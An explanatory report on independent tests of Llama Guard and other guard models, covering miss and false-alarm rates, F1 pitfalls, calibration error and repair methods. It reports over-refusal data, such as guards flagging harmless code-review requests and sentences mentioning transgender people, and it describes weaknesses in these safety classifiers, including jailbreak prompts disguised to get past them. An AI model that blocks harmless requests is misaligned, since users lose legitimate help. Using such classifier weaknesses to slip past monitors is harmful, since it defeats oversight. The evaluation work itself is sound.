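# Independent tests of Llama Guard and other guard models: accuracy, false alarms, calibration and generalisation

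## What is a guard model, and what does an independent test of one measure?

A guard model is a language model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe. It runs alongside a chatbot as a separate system and checks users' messages, the chatbot's replies, or both. Companies add guards because a chatbot's own safety training sometimes fails, for instance when a user finds a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around that training. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is the best known. Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Mistral AI and the Qwen team have since released their own.

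Makers usually publish test results with a guard, and the results usually favour it. Outside researchers have also run their own tests. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) compared 13 models on 40 datasets. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether nine guards' confidence matches how often their verdicts are right.

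### Where a guard sits

Prompt classification means judging the user's message before it reaches the chatbot. Response classification means judging the chatbot's reply before it reaches the user. Many guards can do both.

Checking the prompt stops a harmful request early and avoids the computation needed to generate an answer. Checking the reply gives the chatbot a chance to handle a bad request well, and also covers innocent-looking requests that produce harmful answers. However, Artificial Analysis points out in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* that the operator may have to hold back the text until the check has finished, which delays the reply. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts reduced safety violations more than filtering replies did, but it also raised the overall refusal rate more, according to Meta's model card, copied on Hugging Face's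 *Llama Guard 4 12B* page.

### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Older moderation tools, such as OpenAI's moderation service and the Perspective API, return scores for a fixed list of categories. Llama Guard takes the list of categories as part of its input and writes its answer as text. The paper *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a single prompt with four parts. The first states the task, which is to check either the user's messages or those of the chatbot (the "agent"). The second is the policy, a numbered list of forbidden content categories with descriptions. The third is the conversation, and the fourth gives instructions on the form of the answer.

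The first line of that answer is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line gives the codes of the categories the text violates. In an example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the agent suggests going to the zoo and stealing one. The question is safe, but the agent's answer is unsafe under code O3, criminal planning.

The Llama Guard 4 template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* works the same way. To check a user's message, the developer leaves out the reply. To check a reply, the developer includes the user's message for context, and the template limits the verdict to the last message.

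Since the policy is part of the prompt, a developer can delete a category, rewrite its description or paste in a different list without retraining the model. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to handle such changes. In some training examples they removed categories that the text did not violate. In others they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge only by the categories in the prompt. How well a guard performs under an unfamiliar policy still has to be tested.

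This procedure doesn't require a specially trained model. An ordinary instruction-following model, or general-purpose model, can do a guard's job when given the same kind of prompt, and testers often include one for comparison.

Behind the written verdict there is also a number. Before a language model produces its next word, it computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues take the scores of the two label words, ignore all the others, and convert the pair into a probability:

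p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

Here z_safe and z_unsafe are the scores of the two words. The exponential makes both numbers positive, and the division makes the two probabilities add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. If "unsafe" scores 3 and "safe" scores 1, the probability of "unsafe" is 0.88. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 5 in favour of "unsafe" gives 0.99. The calculation is the same for guards that use other label words, such as "harmful" and "unharmful" or "yes" and "no".

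If the model writes the word with the higher score, the operator is in effect using a threshold of 0.5. An operator who cares more about missed harm can flag everything above 0.2 instead, but this causes more false alarms. Calibration is the agreement between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. Even an accurate guard can be poorly calibrated. If it is well calibrated, it is right 88% of the time when it states a confidence of 0.88.

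### From Llama Guard to Llama Guard 4

Meta built the first Llama Guard on Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama 2 model, and gave it a policy with six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. It built Llama Guard 2 on Llama 3 8B.

Llama Guard 3 came in three sizes, with 1 billion, 8 billion and 11 billion parameters. LLMReference's catalogue *Llama Guard Models by AI at Meta* dates the 8-billion version to July 2024 and the other two to September 2024. Meta's documentation lists 14 categories for Llama Guard 3, including defamation, elections, intellectual property and the abuse of code interpreters. The 1-billion version has 13, according to Microsoft Foundry's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* page. The 11-billion version handles images as well as text.

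Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and 14 categories, and accepts several images in one prompt. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that routes each word through a few of its many sub-networks. Meta kept only the sub-network that processes every word, then trained the result as a safety classifier.

Llama Guard 4 appears to be the newest version. Meta has since moved to a different model family, Muse, and released an open model from it in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The menu on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page lists the Muse models and Llama Guard 4, but no successor to Llama Guard 4. Prompt Guard is a different tool, a pair of much smaller classifiers that check for jailbreaks and hidden instructions and use no content policy.

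### What the scores count

A guard can make two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the guard labels safe, and recall is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it labels unsafe. Some testers instead report specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Precision is the share of the items the guard labels unsafe that are harmful.

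F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean of precision and recall lies closer to the lower of the two, so a guard with near-zero recall scores close to zero even if its precision is perfect. For example, imagine three guards that each judge 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Guard | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
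|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 80 | 10 | 20% | 10% | 89% | 0.84 |
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Flags only blatant cases | 50 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.67 |

The guard that flags everything is useless because it would block every user, yet its F1 is 0.67. The guard that flags only blatant cases has the same F1, but it misses half of the harmful prompts and raises no false alarms. An operator can't tell these two guards apart by F1, so a test is far more informative when it reports the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

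F1 also depends on the share of harmful prompts in the test data. In ToxicChat, a public dataset of real prompts from a chatbot demonstration, only about 7% of prompts are harmful. If the moderate guard kept its 20% miss rate and 10% false-alarm rate on 1,000 prompts with that share, it would correctly flag 56 of 70 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 93 of 930 harmless ones. Its precision would fall to 38% and its F1 to 0.51. F1 scores from datasets with different shares of harmful content are therefore not directly comparable.

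At the other extreme, 19 of the 40 datasets in GuardBench contain no harmless items, and Bassani and Sanchez report only recall for these. A guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on all 19. They warn against using such datasets as evidence of a guard's general quality.

Makers' papers also often report the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. The tester moves the threshold from high to low, plots precision against recall at each step and measures the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect. The area summarises how well the probabilities separate harmful from harmless items over all thresholds, but an operator has to pick one threshold, and the area does not show the error rates at that threshold. Bassani and Sanchez decided against AUPRC because they found it gave too much weight to precision at the expense of recall. It also requires probabilities, which some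 closed systems do not provide.

### Why the tester matters

Meta based its original claims about Llama Guard on AUPRC. Inan and colleagues reported that Llama Guard scored 0.945 on Meta's own test prompts, against 0.764 for OpenAI's tool and 0.728 for Perspective. On ToxicChat the lead was much smaller, 0.626 against 0.588 and 0.532. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Llama Guard scored slightly lower than OpenAI's tool, 0.847 against 0.856. It scored higher, at 0.872, only when the prompt also contained two to four examples for each category.

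Llama Guard has a wide lead on Meta's data partly because it was trained on similar data. Meta's red team, staff whose job is to probe models for faults, labelled 13,997 prompts and the replies to them under the six-category policy. Meta used three quarters of this material for training and the rest for the test, so the same annotators applied the same rules to both. Llama Guard's competitors had no such training, and their policies lacked some of Meta's categories. On prompts about guns and illegal weapons, OpenAI's tool scored 0.035 and Llama Guard 0.798, but none of the eleven categories in OpenAI's tool covers weapons. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that differing policies make fair comparison hard.

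Testers can also choose the threshold. Microsoft's Azure tool grades severity instead of giving a probability, so Inan and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one with the highest average precision on each dataset. If anything, this favoured a competitor, but a less scrupulous developer could use the same method to favour its own product.

A guard's training data can also come from the same dataset as the test. Two of the guards in GuardBench were trained on ToxicChat's training portion, and both reached an F1 of about 0.82 on its test portion, while no other model scored above 0.68. Bassani and Sanchez mark such scores with an asterisk, but outsiders can't always identify them because makers don't always disclose enough about their training data.

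This limits what a buyer can infer from developers' figures, though it doesn't make them false. Qwen (2025) announced state-of-the-art results for its Qwen3Guard, and Mistral AI, in *Introducing Shieldstral*, claims that its 3-billion-parameter guard is better than models up to seven times its size. Both claims rest on the makers' own tests. Meta left competitors out of its Llama Guard 4 results, on the grounds that their policies differ from its own. On English replies, its in-house test found a recall of 69%, so even there the guard missed about three in ten harmful replies. The false-alarm rate was 11% and the F1 was 0.61.

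A test counts as independent when the people who ran it neither built the guard nor have a competing one to promote. Bassani and Sanchez, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, meet that standard, as do Liu and colleagues, who are at universities in Singapore, Denmark and the United States. A paper that introduces a new guard and shows it outperforming Llama Guard is not independent, however careful the work, because its authors chose how to compare the two.

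Several tests are only partly independent. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), published by Red Hat, compares an outside product called Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails. *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, from IBM Research, reports that IBM's guards took six of the top ten places on the GuardBench leaderboard. The datasets and scoring code come from outside IBM, which is a real advantage over an in-house test. But the code and 35 of the 40 datasets are public, and Bassani and Sanchez share the other five with researchers on request. A vendor can therefore run most of the test before submitting a guard to such a leaderboard, and adjust the guard to it.

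The remaining case is a sponsored test. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ran its comparison "in partnership with NVIDIA" and included several NVIDIA guards. The company states that it did the analysis independently, and it published every prompt it used so that others can check its choices. For example, it wrote policies for guards that expect the operator to supply one. The policy it gave Google's ShieldGemma covers more than the four categories Google advertises, so ShieldGemma's score partly reflects how it handles a broader policy than Google intended.

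## How much harmful content do guard models catch, and how much harmless content do they flag?

In independent tests, recent versions of Llama Guard miss about a third of harmful content. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flags about 5% of harmless content. Some other guard models catch more harmful content but also raise more false alarms.

### GuardBench

For GuardBench, Bassani and Sanchez considered more than 100 safety datasets and kept 35, when comparisons of guard models usually covered only a few. Each dataset had to be public, permissively licensed and in English, and its unsafe items had to fit widely recognised kinds of harm, such as violence, hate or self-harm. They excluded datasets of social network posts, because people write differently to a chatbot, and datasets whose safety labels came from an automated tool. They also left out jailbreaks but kept the underlying harmful requests.

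They then added five datasets of their own. Four are machine translations of the English prompts, and the fifth contains 22,180 answers to harmful questions. Half of those answers are safe.

The source datasets use different categories of harm, or none, so Bassani and Sanchez reduced every label to safe or unsafe. A guard model that flags a question about bombs is therefore scored as correct even if it labels the question as hate speech.

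Bassani and Sanchez compared 13 entries: six guards, five older moderation models trained on posts from online platforms, and Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model entered twice with different policies. On the pooled English prompts, MD-Judge, a guard trained from Mistral-7B, had the best F1, at 0.861. Llama Guard 2 scored 0.828 and the first Llama Guard 0.816. Mistral-7B scored 0.804 with its maker's standard moderation prompt. The older moderation models scored between 0.42 and 0.65.

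The guards' scores are less impressive than they look. About 61% of the pooled prompts are harmful, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score 0.76.

Results also varied widely between the datasets behind the pooled figures. The first Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.94 on HateCheck, a set of hateful and harmless statements, and 0.00 on ConvAbuse, a set of abusive conversations with chatbots. It caught only 13% of the cyberattack requests in the MITRE dataset, while Llama Guard 2 caught 87%. But on ToxicChat, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.42, lower than the first version's 0.56.

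Mistral-7B did better than the first Llama Guard on 15 of the 28 English prompt datasets and on seven of the eight conversation datasets, but Llama Guard did better on all six prompt datasets about hate and stereotypes. When Bassani and Sanchez gave MD-Judge's policy to Mistral, Mistral's pooled score rose to 0.856, almost equal to MD-Judge's.

GuardBench provides little evidence about false alarms. Of its 28 English prompt datasets, 19 contain no harmless items, and Bassani and Sanchez report only F1 for the other nine.

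The GuardBench leaderboard now ranks guards by their average F1 across six pools, five of prompts in different languages and one of English replies. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B is first with 0.864, and the top three are still the models that IBM Research announced as the leaders. Llama Guard 3 8B is ninth with 0.783. On English prompts alone it scores 0.825, no better than Llama Guard 2. The leaderboard is a poor guide to current guard models because it lists only 15 models and omits Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard.

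### Guards against general-purpose models

If a small model like Mistral-7B could nearly match dedicated guards, a much stronger general-purpose model might beat them. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn tested this in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), using BELLS, a benchmark developed at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. BELLS includes 330 prompts that directly ask for something harmful, about 30 in each of 11 categories. The general-purpose models got only a short instruction to answer 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, with no policy.

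Llama Guard 4 caught an unweighted average of 63% of these prompts across the 11 categories, and GPT-4 caught 85%. The other five general-purpose models caught between 75% (DeepSeek V3) and 86% (Mistral Large). All six general-purpose models caught every prompt about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Llama Guard 4 caught 70%. On privacy, Llama Guard 4 caught 43% and each of the others caught at least 67%. It beat the other models only on requests for expert advice, where it caught 47% and none of them caught more than 30%.

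Each category has about 30 prompts, so a single prompt changes a category's score by more than three percentage points. Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 had an advantage, because they used it for the first round of labelling before human reviewers checked the harmful prompts. This advantage can't explain the whole result, since the other five models also did much better than Llama Guard 4.

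Mariaccia and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for Llama Guard 4, though they report that GPT-4 flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts and Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged 11.5%. BELLS therefore shows that Llama Guard 4 missed more harmful content, but not whether it was worse overall.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured both missed harmful content and false alarms. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven datasets, roughly half of them harmful, and gave the same items to four guards and six open general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The items include prompts, prompt-reply pairs, dialogue and statements about social groups. For the comparison with guards, Hu left out a dataset of everyday moral judgements, because guards aren't designed to judge whether an action is immoral. The table gives the averages over the other six datasets.

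| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models (average of six) | 32.9% | 18.2% |

All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 missed much more harmful content. Hu links ShieldGemma's misses to its policy, which covers only four types of harm. WildGuard and Aegis also missed less harmful content than the general-purpose average, although each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the six datasets.

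The average for general-purpose models combines very different results. According to Hu's figures for the individual datasets, Llama-3.1-8B flagged about 82% of the harmless items in these six datasets. Without it, the average false-alarm rate would be about 23%. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 11% of harmless items but missed half of the harmful ones. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, flagged about 20% of harmless items and missed 9% of harmful ones.

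The wording of the prompt also strongly affects small models' error rates. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 97% of the harmless prompts, but 33% when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". A general-purpose model's error rates are therefore specific to the prompt used to test it.

BELLS and Safety-Flag seem to support opposite conclusions, but they agree about misses. In both, general-purpose models on average caught more harmful content than Llama Guard did. They disagree about false alarms, and there are good reasons for that:

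- BELLS used the leading commercial models of early 2025, while Safety-Flag mainly used small open ones. Mariaccia and colleagues tried general-purpose Llama models too, but dropped them because they failed to answer the harmful-or-benign question more than half the time.
- BELLS asked for a single digit. Safety-Flag set a multiple-choice question and also asked for a confidence rating.
- The harmless prompts in BELLS are mostly ordinary, such as a question about what to do after a snake bite. Safety-Flag includes many harmless items that resemble harmful ones.

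Hu also tested two small commercial models from OpenAI on all seven datasets for comparison. The newer one, gpt-5.4-mini, had a false-alarm rate of 9.7% and a miss rate of 19.4%. These rates are closer to the BELLS results than to those of the small open models, which suggests that the choice of model explains much of the difference between the two sets of results.

Llama Guard missed roughly a third of the harmful content in each of three tests. Version 4 missed 37% of harmful prompts in BELLS and, in Meta's own test, 31% of harmful English replies. Version 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items in Safety-Flag. The tests used different content, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

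Other guards have since outperformed Llama Guard. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 guards on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them harmful. PolyGuard 8B had an F1 of 0.91 and Qwen3Guard 8B had 0.88. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.73, about what a guard would get by flagging every prompt, and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.67.

Many of the harmful prompts in this test were disguised to get past safety systems, so it was harder than a test of plain requests. The labels came from a majority vote of three general-purpose models, one of them made by the Qwen team, which may have helped Qwen3Guard. Even so, Qwen3Guard's lead over Llama Guard is large, and WildGuard, which has no connection to Qwen, also scored 0.86.

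Wu and colleagues also tested the guards on replies and on the reasoning that some chatbots write before replying, which can contain dangerous details even when the chatbot then refuses. Fourteen of the 18 guards did best on prompts. Llama Guard 4's F1 fell to 0.63 on replies and 0.51 on reasoning.

### Harmless text that looks harmful

Over-refusal means blocking a harmless request because it looks dangerous. XSTest, a hand-written dataset from 2023, tests for it with 250 harmless prompts that contain words typical of unsafe requests. One example is "kill" in a question about stopping a computer program. The dataset also contains 200 harmful prompts, so a guard model can't do well by allowing everything.

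In Bassani and Sanchez's GuardBench tests, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.891 on XSTest. Llama Guard Defensive, a version of the first Llama Guard that NVIDIA retrained with a stricter policy, had an F1 of 0.783. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that the lower score may be a sign of over-refusal.

Llama Guard Defensive's F1 of 0.783 on XSTest could mean that it caught all 200 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 111 harmless ones, or that it missed 71 harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. The first is much closer to its results elsewhere, since it caught at least 95% of the harmful items in most of GuardBench's harmful-only datasets. If it caught a similar share on XSTest, it flagged up to 44% of the harmless prompts there.

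Llama Guard's false-alarm rate was much lower on OR-Bench, another over-refusal dataset. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard flagged 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts (2.2%) and 11 of 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval (1.4%). The paper presents a competing guard, so this isn't an independent test. But there is little reason to understate a competitor's false alarms, and the figures are consistent with the low rate in Safety-Flag.

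A guard model with a low average rate of false alarms can still raise most of them on text about one group of people. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guards on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 22% of those that mention cisgender people. The figures were 48% and 33% for MD-Judge, and 68% and 44% for Qwen3Guard.

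These rates come from sentences that had already triggered at least one of four filters that developers use to clean training data. Many of the sentences therefore contain crude or sexual language, and the rates don't apply to ordinary chatbot traffic. Part of the gap between groups in the guards' flag rates could also come from the words around the identity terms, since a simple list of sexual words flagged 77% of the transgender sentences and 49% of the cisgender ones.

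However, two linguistics students who reviewed 500 of the sentences would have kept 91% of the content that the guards flagged. Stranisci and colleagues asked them to decide whether to remove each text from training data, considering the harm of both removing and keeping it. This differs from judging whether a text breaks a guard's policy, but the answers suggest that the guards often react more to a sentence's topic than to any harm in it.

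Computer code and mathematics can also cause false alarms. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* tests the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells AI protection products. With every filter at its strictest setting in early 2025, the platforms blocked 1, 6 and 131 of 1,000 harmless prompts. On the first two platforms, every blocked prompt was a request to review code. The third platform's 131 blocked prompts included 25 code review requests and 95 mathematics questions. The tests covered whole filtering systems, so the results may not apply to any particular guard model.

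### What the error rates mean for a million prompts

Most of these datasets are between a third and two thirds harmful, but most people who use a chatbot ask for nothing harmful. Suppose an operator receives a million prompts, of which 10,000 (1%) are harmful. With the error rates from Safety-Flag, Llama Guard 3 would catch 6,550 harmful prompts and miss 3,450. Although its false-alarm rate is below 5%, it would also flag 47,520 of the 990,000 harmless prompts, so only about one in eight of its flags would be correct.

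Whether this is acceptable depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Hu combines the two errors in a cost formula:

R = (1 − π)FA + πλMiss

Here π is the share of prompts that are harmful, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the number of false alarms considered as bad as one miss. R is the average number of false alarms per prompt, counting each miss as λ false alarms. For Llama Guard 3 with π = 0.01 and λ = 10, R is 0.99 × 0.048 + 0.01 × 10 × 0.345 = 0.082, or the equivalent of 82 false alarms per 1,000 prompts.

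The next table shows the same calculation for Hu's other models and for using no guard, which gives no false alarms and a miss rate of 100%.

| Cost per 1,000 prompts, 1% harmful | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 43 | 88 | 289 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51 | 82 | 220 |
| WildGuard 7B | 131 | 141 | 184 |
| Aegis 7B | 187 | 202 | 269 |
| General-purpose average | 328 | 344 | 417 |

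The best choice differs in each column. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the operator is better off with no guard. Llama Guard 3 is worth using only when a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm, and WildGuard becomes the better choice when a miss is about 35 times as bad. Artificial Analysis similarly recommends guards that rarely flag harmless content for consumer chat and creative tools, and guards that miss as little as possible for clinical tools and child safety.

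A harmful prompt that gets past the guard still has to get past the chatbot's own safety training. Unit 42 found that the chatbot often refused such prompts, which reduces the average harm from a miss and weakens the case for a guard with many false alarms.

Second, ordinary users write fewer prompts that look dangerous than the people who design safety datasets do. *HE-Guardrail* reports that Llama Guard flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts on AlpacaEval. If Llama Guard 3 flagged harmless prompts at that rate, false alarms in the example would fall from 47,520 to about 13,500, but two out of three flags would still be wrong.

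## Can a guard model's confidence be trusted?

A guard model's confidence is only a rough guide to how often it is right. Guards tend to be more confident than their accuracy justifies, and the gap varies widely between datasets. Low confidence helps identify verdicts that a person should check, though much more for some models than for others.

### What confidence is for, and how testers check it

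Operators use a guard model's confidence to set a threshold for flagging messages and to send doubtful cases to a person. The model's probabilities must be accurate for a threshold of 0.2 to flag the messages with at least a 20% chance of being harmful. An operator with labelled messages from its own service can instead test several thresholds on them and keep one with acceptable error rates. The probabilities then don't need to be accurate, as long as harmful messages score higher than harmless ones.

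The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that are correct. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. For example, if an overconfident guard gives 100 verdicts at 95% confidence and 80 are correct, all the verdicts fall into one bin and the ECE is 15%. An underconfident guard that is right 95% of the time at 80% confidence also has an ECE of 15%, because the formula takes the absolute value of the gap.

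### How well calibrated are guards?

Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guards on 12 datasets, using 15 bins. On prompts, the average was 28.5% for the first Llama Guard, 22.9% for Llama Guard 2 and 16.1% for Llama Guard 3. WildGuard had the lowest average, 14.4%. On replies, the three Llama Guard versions showed no improvement, with averages between 22.7% and 24.0%, and MD-Judge did best at 11.4%. Even the best averages are above 10%, which Liu and colleagues describe as poor.

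One study found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts on one set of prompts with more than 90% confidence. Calibration also depended heavily on the dataset. WildGuard's expected calibration error was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts, and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

Calibration on replies also depends on which chatbot wrote them. When Liu and colleagues tested replies to jailbreak prompts, the first Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. It was close to zero on replies from GPT-4 and Claude 2, because these chatbots refused and a refusal is easy to judge. Meta trained Llama Guard on replies from Llama models, which may explain part of the difference between Llama 2 and Solar. But the test used only 33 to 69 replies from each chatbot, and ECE tends to come out too high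 in small samples.

Another experiment suggests that the Llama Guard models partly classify the prompt when they are supposed to classify the reply. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every reply with a single space. Although a blank reply is harmless whatever the user asked, Llama Guard 3's average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. The first two versions of Llama Guard showed the same pattern.

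A single word can also greatly change a guard model's confidence. The first Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the prompt was only a space, and 18.2% when it was only the word "unsafe".

### Do the figures add up?

One result from Liu and colleagues is hard to reconcile with overconfidence. On HarmBench-adv, a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. That F1 means the guard made about 0.155 errors for every harmful prompt it correctly flagged. Its error rate was therefore at most 0.155 / 1.155, or about 13%, which is well below its ECE and would occur only if it correctly passed no harmless prompts.

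An overconfident guard's ECE can't exceed its error rate. Confidence never goes above 100%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin is at most the share of wrong verdicts in that bin. If WildGuard were overconfident on these prompts, its ECE would be 13% or less.

The appendix repeats the figure of 34.9% and shows that WildGuard is not an isolated case. It gives miss rates and false-alarm rates for the three Llama Guard versions on seven prompt datasets. If overall error rates are calculated from these and the number of harmful and harmless prompts in each dataset, the ECE is higher than the error rate in 19 of the 21 cases. On HarmBench's ordinary harmful prompts, for example, the first Llama Guard missed 49.8% but had an ECE of 68.1%.

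One possible explanation is that the guards are underconfident when they are right. For WildGuard's ECE to reach 34.9%, its correct verdicts on the jailbreak prompts would need an average confidence of about 75% or less. This is possible, but on other prompts most of its confidences were above 90%. Liu and colleagues also tried a correction meant to lower overconfident scores. It should have raised the ECE of an underconfident guard, but WildGuard's ECE barely changed, falling to 34.3%. The other explanation is that the ECE and the error rates don't match, for instance because they come from different sets of verdicts. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

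The exact ECE values therefore call for caution, especially on the two prompt datasets that contain only harmful items. Those two datasets also account for nearly all of the apparent improvement from Llama Guard to Llama Guard 3. Without them, the average ECE on prompts is 19.7% for Llama Guard, 20.7% for Llama Guard 2 and 19.2% for Llama Guard 3. Excluding them also raises WildGuard's average to 18.1%.

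Hu's Safety-Flag results pass the same check. About half of the items are harmful, so the error rate is roughly the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

| Model | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 7B | 18% | 7.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 12% | 9.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 20% | 15.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 27% | 17.8% |
| General-purpose models (average of six) | 26% | 20.5% |

The guards' ECE averages 13% on datasets that don't overlap with their training data. That is better than the 20.5% average for general-purpose models, but still poor by Liu and colleagues' standard.

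*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar ECE, 13.8%, for a newer guard, Qwen3Guard. This isn't an independent result, because Lek and colleagues compare Qwen3Guard with their own guard, for which they report an ECE of 8.8%.

### Can operators repair the confidence?

Liu and colleagues tested three ways to correct a guard's probabilities without retraining it.

**Temperature scaling** divides the gap between the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" by a fixed number, T. If "unsafe" scores 3 higher than "safe" for a message, the model's confidence that the message is unsafe is normally 95%. With T = 3, the gap becomes 1 and the confidence falls to 73%. The tester chooses the T that best fits the probabilities to a set of labelled examples. The word with the higher score stays ahead, so no verdict changes at the usual threshold of 0.5. An operator who uses another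 threshold has to adjust it, because a threshold of 0.8 would catch this message before scaling but not after.

**Contextual calibration** needs no labelled examples. Ideally, a guard would favour neither label when given a blank prompt, so the tester treats any preference as bias. The first Llama Guard gives a blank prompt 75.5% for "safe" and 24.5% for "unsafe". If it gives a real prompt 60% for "safe" and 40% for "unsafe", the tester divides 60 by 75.5 and 40 by 24.5, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The probability of "unsafe" rises from 40% to 67%, so this method can change verdicts.

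**Batch calibration** estimates the bias from the guard's average probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled messages. It assumes that a strong average lean towards one label is a fault in the guard, so the correction goes wrong when most of the messages really are harmful or harmless.

The table gives average ECE in percent.

| Guard and task | No repair | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
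| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard, replies | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Llama Guard 3, replies | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| MD-Judge, replies | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

Most of the gains are small, and several guards got worse. Contextual calibration failed badly on WildGuard, which assigns a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe. After the correction, WildGuard would flag any prompt to which it originally assigned more than a 0.5% probability of being unsafe. This cut its ECE to almost zero on the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

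Batch calibration raised WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.3% to 30.6% on HarmBench's harmful prompts, because it treated the model's correct leaning towards "unsafe" as bias. Ordinary chatbot traffic is nearly all harmless, so there the method could shift predictions towards "unsafe" and cause more false alarms.

Temperature scaling worked far better in Safety-Flag. Fitting one temperature per model cut the ECE of the general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral-7B's fell from 19.8% to 3.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 36.8% to 11.8%.

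The main reason for the difference is probably the data used to choose T. Hu pooled the items from all seven datasets, fitted T on half of them and tested it on the other half, so both halves contained the same kinds of content. Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets. This lowered the first Llama Guard's ECE from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest itself, but only from 28.6% to 26.0% on prompts from WildGuardMix. When they fitted T on 100 examples from WildGuardMix instead, the ECE on WildGuardMix prompts fell to 19.9%.

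They also capped the temperature at 5, while five of Hu's six models needed a higher one. Hu didn't recalibrate the dedicated guards, so guards may benefit less than general-purpose models do.

Even with suitable data, a single temperature can't correct a guard whose "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts aren't equally reliable. On the WildGuardMix prompts, the first Llama Guard's error rates imply that about 93% of its "unsafe" verdicts were correct, but only 67% of its "safe" verdicts were. Lowering confidence in both by the same rule will leave the confidence wrong for at least one of them.

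### Does low confidence pick out the errors?

If a person reviews the doubtful cases, an operator may not need accurate probabilities, but the guard's errors should be concentrated among its least confident verdicts. A well-calibrated model can fail this test. For example, a model that is right 68% of the time and gives every verdict a confidence of 68% would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help the reviewer choose which verdicts to check.

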